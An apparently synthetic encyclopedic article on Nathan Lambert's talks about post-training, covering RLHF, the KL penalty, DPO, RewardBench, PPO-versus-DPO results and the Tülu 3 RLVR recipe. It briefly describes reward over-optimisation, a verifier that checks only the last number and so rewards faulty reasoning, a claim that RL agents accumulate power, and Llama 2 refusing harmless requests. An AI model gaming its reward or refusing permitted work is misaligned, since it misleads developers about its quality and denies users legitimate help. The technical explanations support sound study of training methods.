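# Nathan Lambert's lectures and conference talks on post-training

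## Who Nathan Lambert is, and his first lectures on RLHF, 2022 to 2023

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher known for his work on post-training, the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model is a language model that can only continue a text, one token, or word fragment, at a time. Lambert studied electrical and computer engineering at Cornell, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Nathan Lambert*, and began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017, planning to work on microscopic machines. He recalls in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in Interconnects, the newsletter he founded, that he decided on arrival that AI was the field to be in, although two prominent researchers there declined to advise him. He finished in 2022, having worked on robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a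 numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. He joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, in May 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, in October 2023. At Ai2 he led post-training for the open Olmo models. He left in June 2026, according to AI Engineer, and now directs Trillium Labs, which he describes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) as his new post-training non-profit.

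Lambert became a lecturer because of ChatGPT. He writes that he wasted his time at Hugging Face until OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Many people who built language models were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, but Lambert knew it from robotics. He and his colleagues wrote an explainer, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which Hugging Face published on 9 December 2022. It went viral, and the company had him form a team around the topic. By his own account, he learned about language models during 2023, while he was already teaching others to train them.

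### How RLHF works

Training adjusts a model to lower the value of a formula called the loss function. This formula is easy to write for predicting the next token, but nobody knows how to write one for whether an answer is fair, ethical or safe. Lambert's early lectures start from this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the slides for a talk on 9 March, Lambert (2023) wrote, "Do not write a loss function for preferences, model them!" This approach depends on people finding it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. For example, most people cannot write a good poem, but they can say which of two poems they like better.

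His fullest spoken account of the method is Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast episode of January 2024 in which he re-recorded a Stanford lecture. There he counts three stages, and each needs the one before it. (In 2022 and early 2023 he counted pretraining as the first and treated fine-tuning on human-written answers as an optional part of it.)

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Engineers collect prompts with good answers, such as questions and replies from the programming site Stack Overflow, and put them into a fixed chat format. They then keep training the base model to predict the next token of those answers. The model learns to answer a question, where before it might have continued with more questions. Lambert told the podcast's listeners that this stage would matter more to most of them than anything after it, because it is cheap and the loss is simple.

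Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. People read two answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer, often on a scale from one to eight on which four or five means a near tie. Researchers had tried asking for a mark from 0 to 10 on each answer separately, and Lambert says it did not really work. To get from comparisons to scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from the 1950s:

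P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

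To train the reward model, engineers change the final layer of a language model so that it outputs one number. They run the chosen and rejected answers through it together and minimise −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. OpenAI and Anthropic write this loss in different forms, but Lambert points out that you can turn one into the other with a little logarithm algebra.

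In the last stage the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm in those years was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Left to itself, it would find whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate: punctuation, strange tokens, plain gibberish. The standard guard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The aim is then to maximise the average, over prompts x and the model's own answers y, of

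r(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets how much drifting costs. The average of the bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.4 and a log-probability ratio (the bracket) of 12 has a net reward of 2.4 − 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. A ratio of 12 means the trained model is about 160,000 times more likely to write that answer than the reference was. A second answer with a reward of 2.0 and a ratio of 5, a factor of about 150, has a net reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Training therefore favours the second answer, although its reward is lower, whereas with β at zero it would favour the first.

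Lambert said there was little published work on the penalty, though many practitioners knew that the method fails without it. He also warned that people often confuse this penalty, which applies to the text, with PPO's separate KL constraint, which limits how far one update can move the model.

RLHF seems rather limited to someone trained in reinforcement learning. A robot's actions change its surroundings, which affects what it does next, whereas a language model in RLHF writes one answer to a prompt, receives a score and is then given an unrelated prompt. Researchers call that a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and Lambert concedes that some of his colleagues would not call it reinforcement learning at all.

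### Copying ChatGPT in the open

In December 2022, Lambert gave his first big lecture on RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Zero to chatGPT*, as a Hugging Face live session with Thomas Simonini, who wrote the company's reinforcement learning course. The lecture traced the method to work outside language modelling. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people score a program's moves in Tetris. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour, and in some simulated tasks the agent learned faster from those comparisons than from the task's real reward. OpenAI applied the idea to text, most visibly in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts.

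Lambert ended the lecture with open questions. According to Video Highlight's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a machine-made summary with many garbled names, he said that PPO was not strictly necessary and that some people doubted whether the process needed reinforcement learning at all. He also wondered about offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset and would make training cheaper without reducing the cost of labels. The doubts about PPO and reinforcement learning proved well founded. Within a year, many open projects had replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model.

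By 9 March 2023 he had a programme. The subtitle of that day's talk was *Pathways to Open Reproduction of ChatGPT*, and much of it was an inventory of what outsiders lacked:

- Prompts and answers. Academic datasets served benchmarks, while a chatbot needs very good examples of the things people really ask.
- A starting model. Meta's LLaMA and OPT, Google's Flan-T5, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and the BLOOM models were all available in some form, but nobody had openly released an instruction-tuned model as good as GPT-3.5.
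- Human labels. Vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI sold them at a high price, and a real product would also need interface work and people attacking the model at scale to find its faults.

Lambert estimated that open models were about 1.5 years behind closed ones, adding "for now!" The slide gives no data for this, so it is best read as an informed guess. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September 2026, based on fits to task-length and benchmark data. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, but differences in method are unlikely to explain so large a drop. The drop applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In March 2023, though, Lambert was asking mostly for the recipe, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe. When he left Ai2, he judged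 that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been".

His advice to academics was to study "one module at a time". A university group could not rebuild ChatGPT, but it could change a single part of the pipeline and hold most of the rest fixed. He thought the language model itself was the hardest part to research. Preference modelling seemed more approachable, with open questions about whether pairs are the best form of comparison, how to clean the data, and how big the reward model should be relative to the model it trains. For the algorithm, he suggested working on stability and reducing the number of settings to tune, and he again asked whether reinforcement learning was necessary. He also described what had disappointed his own team, including two standard PPO refinements that gave "meh results". To keep training runs from diverging, the team lowered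 the learning rate and watched for spikes in the gradients, and they saved the model often enough to restart if a run failed.

He predicted that open reproduction would feel as if nothing was happening and then arrive all at once, and ten months later he described roughly that pattern. For most of 2023, open groups did little besides instruction tuning. Then came Zephyr, a Hugging Face model he had worked on, which he considered the first public success with RLHF. Many others copied it within weeks.

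### The people who label

In July 2023 Lambert taught a tutorial on RLHF at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Hawaii with Dmitry Ustalov, a crowdsourcing specialist from the data-labelling company Toloka AI. Lambert covered the method, and Ustalov spent about an hour on data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ustalov (2023) recalls that when he asked the audience of hundreds who wanted to do RLHF, everyone raised a hand, but only five or perhaps ten people kept their hands up when he asked who wanted to annotate the data.

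Ustalov's half covered how much data to collect and how to get people to label it well. Published SFT datasets varied widely in size, with 1,000 examples for LIMA, 15,000 for InstructGPT, 28,000 for Llama 2 and 624,000 for WizardLM. Two Meta papers even seemed to disagree on the principle. LIMA argued that a model already knows nearly everything and needs only to see the right format, while the Llama 2 paper credited RLHF for its model's writing ability. Ustalov's rule of thumb was at least 10,000 prompts for SFT and 100,000 comparisons for the reward model, and he put quality ahead of size for both. He admitted that such numbers came from trial and error and had no theory behind them.

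Ustalov argued that the main difficulty is getting annotators to understand the task as its designer does, and that splitting the task up helps most. One person writes an answer, and others, working from the same instructions, vote on whether it is good. A hard writing problem then becomes a matter of combining yes and no votes, which statisticians have had tools for since the 1970s. Preferences are harder to check because they have no correct answer. Ustalov's solution was to include comparisons with an obviously worse answer, for example one from a weaker model, and see which annotators got them wrong.

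Lambert said on *RLHF 201* that his team had tried collecting preferences at Hugging Face and had found the work unpleasant, because each click required reading several paragraphs of machine text. Many of the comparisons were between two bad answers, and the team did not know whether it could use them. He guessed that Meta had paid six to eight million dollars for Llama 2's roughly 1.5 million comparisons, or four to five dollars each. His earlier estimate was about four times too high because he had overlooked that each turn of a conversation counts separately.

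### Objective mismatch

In August 2023 Lambert gave a talk, *Objective Mismatch in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on a deeper problem that remains even when labels are careful. Developers want a model that serves its users, but the algorithm maximises the score from a reward model, which imitates the judgements of paid labellers, who stand in for the users. That score is at best correlated with how well the model serves users, so a higher score need not mean a better model. Lambert had set out the argument at the start of that month in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, on Interconnects, after hearing John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT at OpenAI, speak at ICML.

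Schulman calls the resulting failure over-optimisation. As training raises the proxy, the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while doing worse on new data. With over-optimisation, the score may keep rising on new prompts too, and only a different kind of measurement, such as asking real users, would reveal the decline. The KL penalty helps by limiting how much the model can change to increase its reward, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

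Lambert knew the pattern from robotics. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond, then uses those predictions to choose actions. The two steps have different goals, so better predictions do not always lead to better actions. He co-wrote a survey of proposed remedies, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The problem seems worse in RLHF. A robot's predictions can be checked against the physical world, but Lambert said he did not know what a preference model encodes, or what he would want it to encode.

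The argument from proxies is sound, but the public measurements of over-optimisation in 2023 were indirect, and Lambert complained about this. Researchers would train a "gold" reward model on human data, treat its scores as the truth, train other reward models on its labels, and then watch the gold score rise and fall as they optimised against the copies. That shows over-optimisation, but only relative to another model. Only the companies could measure how early it sets in for real people, with reward models the size of those behind GPT-4. Lambert was also unsure about using KL divergence to measure how far training had gone, since that put one proxy on top of another. He advised small groups to begin with something gentler than PPO: generate many answers, keep those the reward model ranks highest and, if need be, fine-tune on them.

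Stephen Casper and colleagues published a harsher critique at about the same time, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Written from the standpoint of AI safety, it listed problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the final policy, and labelled each as tractable or fundamental. Lambert was glad to have the list in one place but thought many of the labels were reversed. His main complaint was that the paper presented flaws in the current technical set-up as arguments against the idea of RLHF. He said his favourite item was the claim that optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to accumulate power. He still recommends the paper to learners in Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, as a critique mostly from the safety side.

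His complaint is convincing for problems such as unstable training and careless labelling, which are faults of a set-up that engineers can reduce. It is less convincing where people disagree. On the podcast, one of the hosts raised Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Lambert replied that developers "just aggregate", and that they can do so because they limit the comparisons to correctness and style and avoid contested values. That describes the practice fairly, but Casper and colleagues' point still applies to any question on which values differ.

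### *RLHF 201* and a borrowed lecture

When Lambert re-recorded the Stanford lecture, he added more mathematics and some comments on evaluation, but told his listeners to care less about the equations. He now said that reinforcement learning was a small part of doing RLHF, and that data and infrastructure determined the result. Reward models at the time ranked the two answers in a held-out pair correctly in only 65 to 75% of cases. Human labellers agreed 60 to 70% of the time, and he put GPT-4 at around 80%. One of the hosts said a human data point cost perhaps ten dollars, compared with a tenth of a cent for one from OpenAI's model. Lambert expected open projects to keep using synthetic preferences, but said that good human-written instructions were still worth paying for.

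He used the episode to correct a common misunderstanding of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing human judges with a model that follows written principles. He had expected the method to check each answer against the principles. In the published version, a model draws one principle from a few dozen and chooses whichever of two answers fits it better. The pair then goes into the preference data without the principle, so the data reflects the values only as an average over many such choices.

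He advised most startups not to use RLHF unless it gave them a clear edge in their niche. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, RLHF raised some exam scores and lowered others, so he called it a powerful tool for changing a model but a poor one for raising scores. Of his judgements from this period, this one has proved the least reliable guide to reinforcement learning in general, because training on answers that a program can check has since raised scores a great deal. But he was talking about rewards learned from preferences, and for those it was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

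Other teachers had started to use Lambert's material by then or soon after. Diyi Yang credits him and the Hugging Face explainer, along with another Stanford lecture, in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture for Stanford's course on human-centred language processing. Yang's slides follow Lambert's order closely, from the impossibility of writing a suitable loss function to the three stages, and even keep his example of a Reddit user unsure about a computer science PhD. Lambert's March 2023 talk ended with progress towards an open ChatGPT, but Yang ends by pointing out that labellers have unreliable preferences and reward answers that sound authoritative whether or not they are true, and that somebody has to decide whose values the labellers represent.

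## The two Stanford lectures of 2024 on open models and DPO

In *Aligning Open Language Models*, a lecture to Stanford's CS25 seminar on 18 April 2024, Lambert defined alignment as training a model to mirror what a user wants, with any loss function. AI safety researchers usually mean something more demanding, that a system's aims match what people intend even when nobody is checking its work or its supervisors can no longer judge it. A model that helps a user commit fraud is aligned in Lambert's sense, but few safety researchers would call it aligned. His usage was the normal one among people building open models. In *Zephyr*, for example, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe their chat model as aligned to user intent and say they did not consider whether it produces harmful outputs or illegal advice.

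A month later, on 21 May, Lambert (2024) gave the lecture *Life after DPO* in CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. It covered much of the same history and added unfinished research from Ai2.

### Open models before DPO

The history starts with Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023. They took 175 tasks, used an OpenAI model to generate more like them and answer them all, and fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA on the resulting 52,000 examples. Other groups copied the method, and for a while there seemed to be a new model every week. Machine-made prompts were rather uniform, so builders also used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. These were much more varied, but the people who shared them had never agreed to this use, and Lambert called it a legal grey area.

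OpenAssistant, released in April 2023, was the main exception to the use of synthetic data. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated its 161,443 messages in 35 languages. In May 2024 it was still the only open human-written dataset of that size, and Lambert said the field needed more projects like it.

The dispute over Llama 2 came next. Meta's chat model refused harmless requests, most famously a question about how to kill, or stop, a Python process. Some builders responded by deleting refusals from the training data to make "uncensored" models. Lambert found the name confusing because nobody had censored the models in the first place, but he took no position on how much a model should refuse.

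CarperAI got PPO to work on an open chat model by April 2023, but few other developers of open models managed it.

### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from the usual RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty. If you could solve it exactly, the best model would be

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer and scale it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But you can rearrange the equation to give the reward:

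r(x, y) = β × log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels. What remains is the log-ratio that the KL penalty is based on. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the language model's own log-ratios (times β) in place of the scores.

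Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The model has become about seven times more likely than the reference to write the chosen answer and about twenty times less likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, multiplying by β gives 0.5, sigmoid(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the two log-ratios in the example were swapped, the loss would be 0.97.

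Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight is 0.38 for the correct order and 0.62 for the reversed one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely.

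Developers of open models liked DPO because it is easy to run. PPO has to generate answers throughout training, which is slow, and must also keep a reward model and usually a value model (which predicts future reward) in memory. DPO needs only the probabilities that two copies of the language model give to existing text, which standard training libraries already compute. Lambert cautioned that this did not make DPO the better algorithm in the long run. People make progress faster with a method they can run, and sometimes that matters more than the method's limits.

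### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and a tiny learning rate

The DPO paper came out on 29 May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert recalled that everyone read it but nobody knew what to do with it yet, and that he and others nearly lost hope in the method. Zephyr, the first model trained with DPO to attract wide attention, appeared more than four months after the paper.

Part of the delay had little to do with DPO, since Zephyr relied on Mistral 7B, a better base model than open builders had in May, and on a new preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage, they used UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models that GPT-4 had rated. They used the best-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other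 three. No humans labelled the data, and a training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

The other missing piece was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. For DPO, the Zephyr team used 5e-7, or 0.0000005, which is one-fortieth of the rate for their SFT stage. Practitioners joke that the only learning rate anyone needs is 3e-4, which is 600 times higher than Zephyr's, so people could easily have tried DPO at too high a rate and given up. The exact value seems less important than the order of magnitude. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) repeated the recipe with a peak rate of 1e-7 and other settings changed too, and got a slightly better chat score than the original.

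Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Ai2 then scaled the recipe up in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They applied nearly the same settings to Tülu 2, their fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and were surprised that training stayed stable even at 70 billion parameters. Lambert, who had just joined Ai2, said that he only helped to finish the project.

In his slides, Lambert tracks progress with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to 80 two-turn prompts on a ten-point scale. The 13-billion-parameter Alpaca scored 4.53, Zephyr 7.34 and Tülu 2 70B 7.89. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter Berkeley model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 8.09, higher than every other model at the time except GPT-4.

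Lambert had limited trust in the test. It had only 80 prompts, and GPT-4 itself scored about 9, which left little room to tell good models apart. Scores also shifted when OpenAI changed GPT-4, or when the tested model happened to generate different answers. He thought a low score reliably identified a bad model, but nobody could say what a small increase meant. When a student asked how to avoid contamination from using GPT-4 as the judge, he had no real answer. The problem is serious here because GPT-4 had also labelled the preference data for Zephyr and Tülu 2, so both models had in effect trained on the judge's preferences.

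The headline scores are also weak evidence of what DPO itself did. Tülu 2 70B already scored 7.49 before DPO, and the 7-billion-parameter version went from 6.30 to 6.27. Ivison and colleagues saw clearer gains on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The 70-billion-parameter version's win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, and multilingual question answering got much worse. This is good evidence that DPO made models better at chat, as GPT-4 judges it, and fairly good evidence that it did not make them more capable.

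### RewardBench

PPO still required a reward model, and in early 2024 there was no standard way to evaluate one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first general test. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher, so random guessing would get 50%. The four main categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A fifth, made of older preference test sets, has half the weight of each of the others.

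Lambert told the CS224N students that Chat Hard was by then the only meaningful category. It consists largely of trick questions. One prompt asks for a metaphor that uses stars. The chosen answer compares stars to diamonds, while the rejected one is a nice line comparing a smile to the full moon. The best open model on his slides scored 98.3 on Chat, 94.7 on Reasoning and 89.7 on Safety, but only 65.8 on Chat Hard. His remark holds for the top models, but Safety and Reasoning scores still differed by 20 points or more among lower-ranked models.

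The test can also score DPO models, since their log-ratios work as rewards. These models did respectably on the main categories but poorly on the older preference sets, where Tülu 2 70B scored 52.8 and ordinary reward models scored about 75. The preferences they had learned did not generalize well to other people's data.

Lambert's plans for a second version of RewardBench included a lower score for guessing, unseen prompts, and a check against PPO training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, did all three. Most items now have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The six categories are factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward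 model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version.

The new test predicts how well a reward model will work in best-of-N sampling, but is a poor guide to how well it will work in PPO training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of picking from 16 answers. Of the 17 reward models the team tried with PPO, the weakest gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 did about equally well. Some top scorers hardly helped because they came from a different model family branch than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise builders to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring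 one, instead of downloading the top scorer.

### PPO against DPO

A central question in both lectures was whether open builders had given something up by choosing DPO. Lambert told the CS25 audience that his colleagues at Ai2 were finding PPO slightly better, and in May he showed their experiment with a note that the data were not final. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, changed one ingredient at a time, and averaged the scores over six areas: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

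| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 |
| DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback instead | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| The same with a 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same with more maths and code prompts | 62.4 |

Better data gave the largest gain, 3.2 points, against 1.2 for switching to PPO. The larger reward model added 0.6, mostly from one school maths test, and the extra prompts made results slightly worse. Lambert had expected the larger reward model to improve results broadly. Another result in the study gave reason to doubt this. A 13B reward model trained on more data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, against 61.0 for the one in the table, but produced a slightly worse model after PPO.

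Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, with the same labelled data for each algorithm, and PPO won every time, by 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. With Llama 3 8B as the base, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. (One sentence in the paper reverses these scores, but the table is clear.) PPO's advantage looks real but small, and PPO required considerably more time and hardware. A small team with a fixed budget would probably have done better to spend it on data.

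Lambert's own summary was "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

### Fresh data and D2PO

One possible reason is that PPO learns from answers the model has just written, whereas ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. As the model changes, those pairs become less like what it would write. Researchers call data "online" if the current model has just generated it or a judge has just labelled it.

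Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, tried to give DPO the same advantage without paying for endless labels. Their method alternates between two jobs:

1. The model writes pairs of answers, a reward model marks the better one in each pair, and the model trains on these cheap "silver" labels with the DPO loss.
2. Every so often, a person or a strong model labels a small number of the new pairs, usually those on which the reward model is least sure. These expensive "gold" labels update the reward model, and the language model trains on them too.

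The second step keeps the reward model up to date. When the researchers left it out, the reward model's accuracy on new answers fell during training, at times to about 50%, no better than chance. With it, accuracy held steady or improved. In one task, D2PO needed about 100 gold labels to reach a level that took 300 with gold labels alone.

A simpler comparison in the paper is more relevant to Lambert's puzzle. The researchers rewarded a small model for using as many different nouns as possible. Ordinary DPO averaged 12 nouns, PPO averaged 24.9, and DPO on fresh answers labelled by a fixed reward model averaged 33.2. This version of DPO also beat PPO on the three other toy tasks. That suggests that much of PPO's advantage comes from fresh data, and less of it from the reinforcement learning update. But most of these models had only 125 million parameters, and the rewards were artificial. In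 a realistic chat setting, D2PO achieved higher reward than the other methods when labels were limited, but AlpacaEval scores showed no consistent pattern.

### Doubts about LoRA

Singhal and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Lambert had advised the CS25 audience to use it only if they had too few GPUs for anything else. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision.

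At Hugging Face, Lambert's team had released tools for doing RLHF this way on a consumer GPU. Weeks later, nobody had trained a really good model with them. He came to suspect an odd limitation in how the gradients flow, though he said this might be a blind spot. Ai2 had some evidence to support him. When Ivison and colleagues used QLoRA for the instruction tuning of Tülu 2, the 7-billion-parameter version had an AlpacaEval win rate of 56.1%, compared with 73.9% for full fine-tuning. The gap was smaller at 70 billion parameters, and there was hardly any gap on factual knowledge.

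Later work has been more favorable to LoRA. In September 2025 John Schulman and others published *LoRA Without Regret* on *Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog, reporting that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if it is set up correctly. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the result, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA needs about 67% of the usual compute. One reader's notes on *LoRA Without Regret* recommend adding the new weights to the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers, and using about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. According to the notes, the finding applies only to small and medium datasets and to reinforcement learning, and LoRA handles large batches less well.

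*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result on programming and maths, using about 100,000 instruction examples in one setting and 20 billion tokens of further pretraining in another. The two findings are compatible if the few parameters LoRA adds can't hold enough when there is a lot to learn. In that case Lambert was right that LoRA has a limit, but wrong about where it lies. He had watched people fail when using LoRA for reinforcement learning, which now seems to be among its best uses.

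### The forecasts

When asked whether open models would catch up with closed ones, Lambert said "probably not ever completely". He put the gap at about a year, and thought it reasonable to wait a few months before anyone could run a new capability on a laptop. His prediction has held up well so far, as Mozilla estimated in 2026 that the gap had narrowed but not closed.

His forecast about recipes has been less accurate. Meta had announced that Llama 3's post-training combined SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of many answers), PPO and DPO. Lambert guessed that each method prepared the model for the next, and predicted that Meta would eventually reduce this convoluted process to one algorithm. His own team's next major recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), used SFT, then DPO, then a new stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

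He was most emphatic about data. Nearly all open research relied on three preference datasets, Anthropic's human comparisons, UltraFeedback and Berkeley's Nectar, and he wanted more, especially data written by people. The PPO study supports his emphasis on data. DPO training on 14 datasets produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, a far larger difference than the one between DPO and PPO. But the best dataset was synthetic, and the worst came from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. Training on those votes made the model much less safe. Carefully collected human data might still have done better, but nobody had released enough of it to test this.

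Lambert's most prescient remark came in the question session, when he was asked about the future of alignment. He said that safety was not the only thing that mattered, and pointed to Q\*, a rumoured OpenAI project, as a hint of how synthetic data and reinforcement learning with search could make models better at code and maths.

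## Talks and a course on verifiable rewards and reasoning, late 2024 to summer 2026

A few months after the Stanford lectures, Lambert's team at Ai2 released its own version of the idea he had hinted at when he mentioned Q\*, using reinforcement learning to make a model better at maths. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether the answer is right, so there is no need to train a reward model. Other researchers had already done this for maths alone. *Tülu 3* made it one stage of a general recipe, published with all its data and code, and Lambert has used that recipe as an example in his talks ever since.

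### The Tülu 3 recipe

The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Its first stage is choosing prompts. The team gathered about 23 million, nearly 22 million of them from one maths dataset, and used just over a million. Where public data was scarce, they had GPT-4o write new problems, each from the viewpoint of one of about 250,000 invented personas, which kept the problems varied. They left out ShareGPT because of doubts about consent. They also searched for leaked test questions, counting a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt, and removed 11.3% of the examples in one maths dataset as a result.

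SFT then used 939,344 prompts. For DPO, the team built preference pairs with UltraFeedback's method, using newer models to generate the answers and GPT-4o to rate them. This gave 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. They included 19,444 pairs in which one answer came from the SFT model, so the data was partly on-policy. The team picked DPO over PPO mainly because it needed less compute. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one. PPO also scored slightly lower without extra tuning.

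RLVR came last and used only 29,946 prompts. About half were maths problems from two public training sets, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). The rest were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

v(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], where v is 10 if the check passes and 0 if it fails

The second term is the usual KL penalty. Suppose the prompt asks how much change Maya gets from $20 after buying four pens at $3 each. The program takes the last number in the model's answer and compares it with the stored solution, 8. An answer whose last number is 8 gets 10 points. With β at 0.05, the value for the final 8B model, and a log-ratio of 12, the net reward is 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 9.4. An answer whose last number is 12 and which has a log-ratio of 4 gets 0 − 0.05 × 4 = −0.2. The program checks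 only the last number, so a model that reached 8 by faulty reasoning would also get 10 points.

| After this stage | 8B average | 70B average | 405B average | 8B on MATH | 405B on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.6 | 72.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 42.0 | 59.9 |
| RLVR | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 43.7 | 67.3 |

(The averages cover twelve tests for the two smaller models and ten for the largest.)

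DPO raised the average score far more than RLVR did, and at 70B RLVR left it unchanged. Few people would have guessed from these results that RLVR would soon dominate the field. The best hint was the largest model's MATH score, which rose by more than five points in the first 25 training steps. It was still rising when the team ran out of compute and stopped after 75 steps.

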